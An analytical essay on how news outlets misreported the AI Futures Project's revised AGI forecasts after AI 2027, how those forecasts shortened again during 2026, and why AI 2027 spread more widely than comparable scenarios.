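The notes to Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo contain the same mistake. If her team could get his old median wrong after a long conversation with him, a newspaper reporter with a few days and a blog post could easily do so too.

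The December blog post contributed to the confusion. Its opening paragraph called the three to five years a shift in "our median", but they were the difference between two models. Lifland himself had expected the superhuman coder in 2030, but this appeared only after a long explanation, in the section about his adjustments. The team had spent months correcting people who took the story's dates for the authors' beliefs, yet its announcement made a new model sound like a change in those beliefs.

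The new model's website was a smaller problem. It displayed one date for each milestone, calculated from Lifland's settings, and a label in the top left corner explained this. The AI Futures Project points out that the label was clear, but Kokotajlo was the public face of AI 2027, and many visitors would have assumed the dates were his. After the articles appeared, the team switched the default to his settings.

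The authors concede part of this. They call the comparison between the old mode and the new output "wrong, but tricky", because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They also say they did their best to make clear that they were never confident about 2027. That is too generous to themselves, because for a long time the point appeared only in a footnote on the website. But it's true that they were never confident. Even when Kokotajlo's median was 2027, he thought there was about a 50% chance that AGI would arrive later.

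A determined reporter could have found the right numbers. Astral Codex Ten had reported on launch day that Kokotajlo's median was now 2028, and he had explained the change on X that February. It would have been quicker to ask him which of his April forecasts corresponded to "around 2030".

One early reviewer of the scenario had expected that something unlikely would cause a delay, and that people would look back and think the forecast had been too fast. He wished AI 2027 had predicted this reaction somewhere more visible than a footnote. Newspapers might not have reported a clearer warning, but the authors could at least have pointed to it in January.

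A reader of the correction suggested instead using a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as intelligence analysts do. This probably wouldn't have helped, because "most likely year" is already precise, and the Guardian and the Independent both repeated it accurately before comparing it with a different kind of number. A small table of each author's old and new medians would have helped more.

### After the correction

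The team wrote to the contact address of each publication. The team says only one replied, denying that anything in its article was wrong. Someone advised the team to write directly to the reporters and their editors. Neither The Independent's article nor the Irish Examiner's copy of the Guardian article carries a correction.

Wiblin recorded his episode two days after the team's post, and he understood the old forecast better than the newspapers had. He told listeners that the hype about AI 2027 had run "a touch ahead" of what people believed. He said its authors had expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in their story. That would be autumn 2028, between Kokotajlo's early 2028 and Lifland's 2030. He linked to the Guardian's article in his notes without repeating its comparison.

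He also compared the authors' change with the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date for a strong form of AGI moved back a little less than two and a half years during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved about as far, although the newspapers presented him as an individual who had backed down.

Wiblin thought many forecasters had been disappointed by reasoning models, which AI companies train on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. People had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, like organising an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from running the models for longer on each problem, which is expensive to keep increasing. Wiblin wasn't sure this explained the change of mood, because AI companies had usually found something new to scale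 when an old method stopped producing gains.

The claim of a seven-year delay persisted after this coverage. On 12 October 2026, more than eight months after the correction, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, published on a small AI news site, that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. Voss had applied the newspapers' date for superintelligence to AGI, for which Kokotajlo's actual median was more than three years earlier. The article was also out of date, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their forecasts earlier again in April.

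## The shorter forecasts of 2026 and who reported them

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in April 2026, slightly in August, and much more sharply in November. The press seems to have paid far less attention to these changes than to the longer forecasts of January, though the evidence for this is limited.

### Sixty-five per cent of the scenario's speed

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. A score of 1 meant that reality had moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 meant half as fast. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

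In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The start of that year was 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the period to December 2027 and the end to the middle of 2029. The team expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for that moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was 2029 at the time, later than the date in the stretched scenario.

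The 65% depends a good deal on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category instead. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The separate results also varied a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the authors had expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
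- OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.
- The lead of the top American company over its nearest rival was two months at most. The authors had imagined three to nine.

The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had decided AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had first thought. Its estimate for the end of 2025 therefore came out close to its original estimate for the beginning of the year. AI's contribution could have grown steadily all year and still scored badly, so the 65% partly reflects the team's revised starting estimate as well as how fast AI progressed.

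### April's reversal

On 2 April, Kokotajlo and colleagues published new medians for the automated coder in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland had put his in mid-2032 in December, so his change may have been slightly larger. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029.

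Most of the change came from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can handle. METR's new version of its measurements showed a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with it. The forecasters had assumed the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now put it at four months and Lifland at 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his threshold for an automated coder from an AI that usually succeeds at three-year tasks to one that usually succeeds at one-year tasks.

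By a rough calculation, the faster trend shortened the forecast about three times as much as the lower threshold did. At 2,000 working hours to a year, a one-hour horizon must double about 12.5 times to reach three years. That takes 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year saves another six months. The team's model is more complicated, since its doublings don't all take the same time.

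The team also mentioned evidence from outside the benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted that AI would soon automate AI research. The team gave these predictions a little weight, reasoning that there would be good reason to doubt an automated coder by 2029 if nobody at the companies expected one.

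The update moved both men's forecasts nearly back to early 2028 and 2030, the dates they had given at launch for the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone.

### Three methods in August

The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came out on 16 August and was mostly about method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that their forecasts had become slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident in them. They had worried for some time about relying on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways of estimating a date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI's help.

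They liked uplift best. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of about 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

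The forecast date is quite sensitive to the starting value for uplift. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which was probably too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. If the forecast starts from 1.04 and everything else stays the same, the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2030.

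Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months drew on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean. The forecasters allowed for exaggeration by the staff, and five months is longer than the doubling time the surveys imply.

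All three methods gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo, but they are less independent than his word "independently" suggests. The same people chose the numbers for each method, and the AI Futures Project concedes in a note that their choices may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he settled on his own numbers for it.

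The team also graded the scenario again and now estimated that actual progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the improvement may have come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench. The team admitted one clear miss, the prediction that China would pool its AI projects in mid-2026, because it thought it would have heard if that had happened.

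In August the forecasters also agreed to predict what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Before then, some had done this while others had predicted what would actually happen, a difference that matters to anyone reporting the dates.

### November, and 2027 again

On 10 November the team published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. In August Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%. Their individual estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. An estimate of 65% puts the median for AGI back in 2027, where Kokotajlo's had been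 in January 2025.

The forecasters' main reason was a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, though it considered anything from 1.3 to three times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they estimated was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, AI's contribution to research had been further behind the scenario than any other measure.

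Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They warned that they had worked quickly and might have made mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

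The forecast therefore depends heavily on one report about one company. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR compared test scores for all Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, and found that the scores began to rise about twice as steeply around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the number that matters most to the forecast.

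The writer Ramez Naam used other companies' data that month to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argued that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the forecasts imply. He found that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time had grown far more slowly between June and October than it does in AI 2027. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable detail, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they looked at. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought people should have changed their minds months earlier, and worried that some were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

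The update's title may cause the team the same trouble as the scenario's title. It uses "will happen" for the explosion, whereas the text uses "likely" and assumes no deliberate slowdown.

### What the searches found

Three searches give some idea of how widely the press reported all this.

| Search terms | Type of search | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project Q1 2026 timelines update Kokotajlo Lifland automated coder median | Web | Two AI news sites, no newspaper |
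| Kokotajlo AI 2027 timeline shorter forecast | News, 4 December 2026 | Five of ten results were January stories about the longer forecast; no newspaper story about the shorter ones |
| AI Futures Project intelligence explosion 2027 after all METR report Anthropic progress twice as fast | News, from 1 November 2026 | Newsletters, reposts and summaries, no newspaper |

None of the searches named the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Mirror or the Washington Post, so any of them may have reported the reversal in a story that a general search missed. The searches show only that coverage of the shorter forecasts was much harder to find, even when the search included the word "shorter".

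The two sites that reported the April update are small. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gave both men's old and new medians correctly and kept to a single milestone. Most newspapers did not do both in January. The other site labelled its article, Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, as AI-generated, and it had eight views after three hours. Smith says the milestone is called "Daniel's Automated Coder (AC) median", which confuses Daniel's forecast with the milestone he was forecasting.

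In November the coverage came mainly from newsletters, such as Zvi's and the one in which 80,000 Hours reprinted Rodriguez's episode. Their writers explain the evidence well, but most of their readers presumably follow AI closely. Someone who had read in a general newspaper in January that the danger had receded was unlikely to see these newsletters.

The January story, by contrast, had spread widely. Besides the outlets already mentioned, two Croatian outlets covered it: tportal in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?") and Večernji list in *Vodeći stručnjak za umjetnu inteligenciju produljio rok mogućeg uništenja čovječanstva* ("Leading AI expert extends deadline for possible destruction of humanity"). Dnes.bg published a Bulgarian version, *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence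 is postponed").

Old figures also stayed in use after the forecasts had changed. In October Voss cited September test results for OpenAI's newest model but still used the January figures for Kokotajlo's forecast. On 9 September the introduction to AI 2027 still linked to "latest forecasts" dated 26 January, although the team had since published two sets of shorter forecasts, so a reporter who checked the scenario's own website would have found the longer dates.

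### Why the longer forecasts got more attention

The size of the change doesn't explain the imbalance. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved just under two years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and three months after that it moved about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's moved about two years in each direction.

Journalists had been comparing 2027 with 2034, rather than one median with another. To anyone who still thought of 2027 as the old forecast, Kokotajlo's new date of mid-2028 would have looked like another small delay. The same confusion that made January's change look enormous could have kept reporters from noticing April's change at all. This is only a guess about what reporters thought, but it follows from the comparison they printed.

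The changing names of the milestones are a weaker explanation. The team had already replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder in December, and newspapers handled the change by writing about "autonomous coding". The name stayed the same in April. It changed again in November, but the title included the words "intelligence explosion" and "2027".

The form of the announcements probably mattered more. The new model released in December came with a website that displayed a date for superintelligence, and most of the January stories used that date. The April post was a short update with no such date in its text, while the August post was long and technical and gave the new medians only in charts. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suggested that the group simplify and unify its message if it wanted to address the public as a single body, but otherwise preferred forecasters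 to keep a variety of views. Still, the April post stated both men's old and new dates plainly, so a reporter who opened it could have written the story quickly.

The blog's readers were still interested. According to the AI Futures Project's list of posts, by early October the December model had 188 likes, the April update 165 and the August one 117. The November update had 209 on the copy of its page that gives these figures. The January post correcting the newspapers had 65. The group also continued to get attention outside the blog. Axios reported its AI 2040 proposal in July, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

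Other AI news may have drawn attention away from the updates. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful new model, five days after the April post. But most weeks have a lot of AI news, and testing this explanation would require counting what else newspapers covered in January. In November the big news was about AI speeding up AI research, which should have made the forecast more topical.

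In January, eWeek's headline described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking the end of humanity, and Bug's described a man who had changed his mind. But newspapers have also printed many headlines in which a doomsayer says the end is closer, so these examples don't show that newspapers prefer forecasters who push their dates back. Showing that would require comparing how newspapers treated many forecasters who moved in each direction.

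The longer forecast may have received more articles only because of a few editors' choices. Antena 3, tportal, Večernji list and Dnes.bg all credit the Guardian and repeat the same experts' remarks. Much of what looks like worldwide interest in the longer forecast came from one newspaper's decision to run a story, which others then translated. If the Guardian had covered the April update in the same way, there might well have been Croatian and Bulgarian articles about that too.

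## Why it spread: the proposed causes compared

AI 2027 reached people by many routes, and people have offered many explanations for its success. By contrast, a single Guardian article did much to spread the news that its authors had lengthened their forecasts.

Some explanations are about the text, which is a story with a year in its title and prose rewritten by Scott Alexander. Others are about the authors, since Kokotajlo had made a successful forecast in 2021 and then broken publicly with OpenAI, while Alexander brought a large readership. Sympathetic organisations promoted the scenario, prominent people such as Vance mentioned it, and YouTube recommended films about it. The public was also very interested in AI by 2025, so perhaps any vivid account of its dangers would have done well.

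Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visits in the first few weeks, before Vance's remark and well before the 80,000 Hours film, so neither can explain the first wave of visitors. Most of the other proposed causes were already present on launch day, which makes their effects hard to separate. The best available test is to compare AI 2027 with similar works that lacked some of them.

### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

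Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) for a workshop on vignettes, meaning detailed imaginary histories of the future. He worked through the years 2022 to 2026 one at a time, much the same method his team later used for AI 2027. He thought most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas reality "isn't trying to entertain anyone". He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account, and challenged anyone who later held this against him to show something they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

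In an introduction to AI 2027 that a forum user called Manuel reposted, Kokotajlo calls it his most popular blog post. But its public was small. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (kokotajlod, 2021), has a score of 38, while titotal's critique of AI 2027 scored 286 on the same forum. These scores reflect votes, and the original was on LessWrong, where more people may have seen it. Still, there is little sign that it reached many people outside the circles that already worried about AI. (The longer title is interesting for another reason. In 2021 Kokotajlo told readers in the title itself that he was describing his median, whereas AI 2027 had the word "mode" in a footnote.)

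Kokotajlo's 2021 post had no famous co-author, press campaign or special website, and it appeared about sixteen months before ChatGPT. It also had no ending, because he wanted feedback before he wrote about 2027 and beyond. In the last year it covers, nobody dies, AI assistants are finally useful, the stock market is booming, and censorship and propaganda have divided the internet into territories. So a detailed, year-by-year history wasn't enough to attract a mass audience in 2021, but too many other things were missing to tell which of them made the difference.

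The post became more valuable with age because readers could check its predictions. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. Alexander opened his launch announcement on Astral Codex Ten by claiming that "He got it all right", then listed some exceptions. AI had beaten people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, America had restricted chip exports to China sooner, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda hadn't happened. Even with those mistakes, his record was much better than most forecasters'. The *New York Times* and others had also covered his departure from OpenAI in 2024, which made him known to journalists. That probably helps explain why Roose came to the office. It explains less well why so many people opened the website, since most had presumably never heard of Kokotajlo.

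### A hopeful scenario from the same team

The AI Futures Project was already well known when it released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, after spending most of a year on the scenario. Axios was the first to report on it, 80,000 Hours interviewed Kokotajlo about it, and Alexander recommended it to his readers.

The AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would. America and China track down an estimated 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They let AI improve slowly until it matches the best human experts, then pause for years to make it safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. By 2035 hardly anyone has a job, and every citizen receives the equivalent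 of $1.6 million a year.

AI 2040 probably had a smaller audience than AI 2027, but the evidence is weak, and no visitor count seems to be public. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion thread *AI 2040* (Tremlett, 2026) had a score of 11, and one commenter had "always struggled to understand who these are supposed to be for". Rodriguez and Cox recorded an interview about AI 2040 within about three weeks of its release. In their introduction, they mentioned the millions who had supposedly read AI 2027 but gave no figure for AI 2040.

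If so, the hopeful plot is only one possible reason. A story in which the main character never makes a mistake has less suspense, whether it ends well or badly. The team was also writing for officials this time. According to Alexander, it cut a section on dividing up the galaxies from the main text because it feared putting off Washington policymakers, and its "more dignified" members removed one of his jokes. He did less of the writing than before and wasn't listed as an author, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

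In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi expected that most people who came across Plan A would never read it and would reduce it to a few sentences. The two points he thought people would discuss most were that AI development should slow down and that this requires a deal with China. People had been hearing both for years. The equivalent summary of AI 2027 is that AI might take over within three years and then kill everyone, which is much easier to remember and much more alarming to repeat.

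AI 2040's smaller audience, whatever the reason for it, counts against the idea that the authors' fame was enough to spread AI 2027. Four of AI 2027's five authors, including Kokotajlo, also signed AI 2040, which had Alexander's readers and the same friendly organisations behind it. The public was almost certainly at least as interested in AI as it had been in April 2025, when AI 2027 came out.

### A memo from June 2028

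Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, came from outside the AI safety community. James van Geelen and Alap Shah published it on 22 February 2026 as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2% by that date, and the stock market has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI, and those workers now spend less. The companies that sell to them lose money and buy more AI to cut costs, which puts more people out of work. The memo includes the example of a former product manager who now drives for Uber and earns a quarter of her old salary.

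McLean (2026), in *Will AI Doom Us All?*, reported 10 million views on X within four days. On the first trading day after publication, the Dow fell 1.7% and the stock market lost about $700 billion, almost all of it in the first hour. Mastercard, DoorDash and the investment firm Blackstone fell further. McLean observed that the three companies seemed to have nothing in common except being mentioned in the memo.

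Those falls suggest that somebody had read well past the headline, which a view count can't show. But traders may sell a share because they expect others to, without believing the story or even reading it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The week the AI scare turned real* that a Bank of America economist compared the fall to a bank run caused by unfounded rumours.

Views on X are also easier to get than visits to a website, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they open it. If one view in ten led to someone opening the memo, it would have had at most a million readers, about the same as the number of visits AI 2027 received in its first few weeks.

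Like AI 2027, Van Geelen and Shah's memo describes invented events as though they had already happened, names a year in the near future, and gives plenty of dates and numbers. *A Blog Post From the 'Near Future' Offers Lessons for Today's Storytellers*, published in the advertising trade outlet Muse by Clios, credits the memo's success to this kind of detail, because people can easily picture DoorDash in trouble, while "AI poses a risk" means almost nothing to them. It also suggests that critics helped by making the memo more visible. This is experienced opinion, not research, but titotal did decide to write about AI 2027 because it kept spreading.

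The memo had no obvious help from the groups that promoted AI 2027, and its authors had no reputation in AI safety. But Lichtenberg calls Citrini the top finance newsletter on Substack. A Fortune (2026) profile describes van Geelen as a former paramedic who had built a reputation for thinking past the headlines, and he had been warning of a white-collar recession since at least April 2025. Shah was an AI entrepreneur and investor, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. So the memo, like AI 2027, started with an audience that trusted at least one of its authors, and it was also about its readers' own money.

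The memo was much clearer than AI 2027 about what it was offering. It stated near the top, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction," and the market fell anyway. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared the reaction to the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which alarmed some listeners even though the broadcasters occasionally announced that it was a drama. (Media historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic.) A more prominent warning about AI 2027's date would have been fairer to readers, but it might not have changed what most people remembered.

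Another essay from the same month counts against the idea that a warning needs a story to spread. Matt Shumer, an AI executive, argued directly that office workers should be afraid, and compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans. By the end of the month his essay had 85 million views on X, more than eight times the figure McLean gave for Citrini. It had been online longer, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large. A story may hold readers' attention, but Shumer's success suggests that people will also share a plain argument if it is about their own jobs.

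### The year in the title

The other three scenarios also have a year in their titles, so a year alone can't explain why AI 2027 spread. But how far off the year is may matter.

| Work | Published | Years until the year in the title | Authors' standing beforehand | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | 5 | Known mainly to people who worried about AI | Score of 38 on one forum |
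| AI 2027 | April 2025 | 2 | A former OpenAI researcher in the news and a famous blogger | Almost a million visits in a few weeks |
| Citrini Research | February 2026 | 2 | A leading finance newsletter | 10 million views on X in four days |
| Shumer's essay | February 2026 | No year | An AI executive | 85 million views on X by the end of the month |
| *AI 2040* | July 2026 | 14 | Famous for AI 2027 | Score of 11 on one forum |

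The two scenarios known to have spread widely were both set about two years ahead. This fits the idea that readers care more about dangers that will arrive soon, but the table has only four scenarios, and the two with near dates also had the more frightening plots.

The AI 2027 team chose its title with the help of a survey. Kokotajlo later wrote that his first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 post. Discussions had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the number 27. In hindsight, he thought the only better option would have been his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like". With that title, the team would have avoided a good deal of trouble with reporters, but it might also have attracted fewer of them. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, a sceptical reader told Kokotajlo that the number 2027 "for better or worse has become your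 claim to fame".

### What people share and what they believe

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied the sharing of articles on a much larger scale. They recorded which of almost 7,000 articles published by the *New York Times* over three months in 2008 reached the newspaper's list of most e-mailed articles. About one in five did. People rated a sample of the articles for the emotions they aroused, and the researchers allowed for how prominently the *Times* had displayed each one.

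Articles that inspired awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to make the list, and sad ones were less likely. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much articles typically differ) in awe or practical usefulness raised an article's chance by 30%. The same increase in anxiety raised it by 21%, while one in sadness lowered it by 16%. Positive articles did slightly better than negative ones overall.

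AI 2027 evokes a lot of awe and anxiety, so its success fits this explanation. Usefulness may help explain the success of Shumer's and Citrini's pieces, which were about their readers' jobs and savings. But the finding on positive articles gives no reason to expect a hopeful scenario to do worse, unless it evoked less awe or anxiety.

The effects are also fairly small. A 30% rise takes an article's chance from about 20% to 26%, which can't explain why one document reaches a million people and another a few thousand. And the study covered newspaper articles that people e-mailed in 2008, before algorithms selected much of what people see online.

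Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied belief rather than sharing. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a test they gave to 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. Half estimated the chance that America and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes everything in the first and adds an invasion. Yet the average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break with the invasion.

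The invasion makes the break easier to imagine by giving it a cause. AI 2027 supplies a cause at every step, from the stolen model to the committee's vote, and each one makes the next step seem more natural but the whole sequence less probable. Kokotajlo's method of writing forwards keeps an author from bending the plot towards a chosen ending, but the author and readers can still mistake a sequence that seems natural for one that is probable.

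The experiment may help explain why readers found AI 2027 convincing and why Alexander found the dangers more concrete once he followed a sequence of events. It is less useful for explaining why readers shared it, since people also pass on stories they think are absurd. Each forecaster in the experiment also saw only one version. Readers who had just learned that the authors' median forecasts were later than the dates in the plot might have judged its details more skeptically, but few retellings mentioned those medians.

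### Who paid for the warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, gives much more weight to organised promotion. She has documented hundreds of groups that call for strict regulation of AI or a halt to it. Fortune (2025) reported that she traces much of their money to a small group of donors in the Effective Altruism movement. They include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. In the title of one article, she puts the movement's funding of the field at half a billion dollars.

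Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the related argument that Effective Altruists and the rationalist community shape the debate about AI risk, and that journalists should say so. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, took Weiss-Blatt's research further and argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured rather than organic.

AI 2027 does have ties to this network. Roose wrote that both Kokotajlo and Lifland had links to Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours grew out of the movement, and its largest funder has for years been the grantmaker that Moskovitz and his wife fund. In his post on Plan A, Alexander says he had recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology the plan relies on. Bankman-Fried is a less plausible backer, since FTX collapsed in 2022, well before Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures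 Project. Not all the money around the scenario came from people hostile to AI companies. Alexander's launch post lists Jonas Vollmer, whose investment firm had bought an early stake in Anthropic, as a member of the team.

Money seems to have mattered more for producing the scenario and the film than for distributing them. A nonprofit could pay people to spend many months on a free document and throw away several drafts, and 80,000 Hours could spend $160,000 on a film. But nearly all of the film's audience came from within YouTube, and the organisation's next film cost slightly more and drew far fewer views. If funding reliably produced an audience, hundreds of funded groups should have had many more successes on the scale of AI 2027. Citrini and Shumer frightened millions of people without any known help from these donors, which counts against Sacks's claim that the distrust is manufactured.

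A reader who broadly supported AI 2027 raised Weiss-Blatt's work with Kokotajlo on the project's blog. The reader disagreed with her conclusions but found her records of the funding thorough, and worried that ordinary people had no good way to decide whom to trust. Kokotajlo replied that accusations of astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement) were false. He pointed out that many members of the public and many leading researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, agree that the risks are real.

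That is a good answer to Sacks but only a partial one to Weiss-Blatt, because donors can help make a view prominent even when the people who hold it are sincere. Readers are better off knowing about the money, even though it doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

Kokotajlo also said in that discussion that being correct came first, explaining the ideas to a wide audience second, and reaching particular powerful groups "maybe third". When someone suggested TikTok, he said he didn't have an account and thought of it as lowbrow; other people made the popular versions of the scenario.
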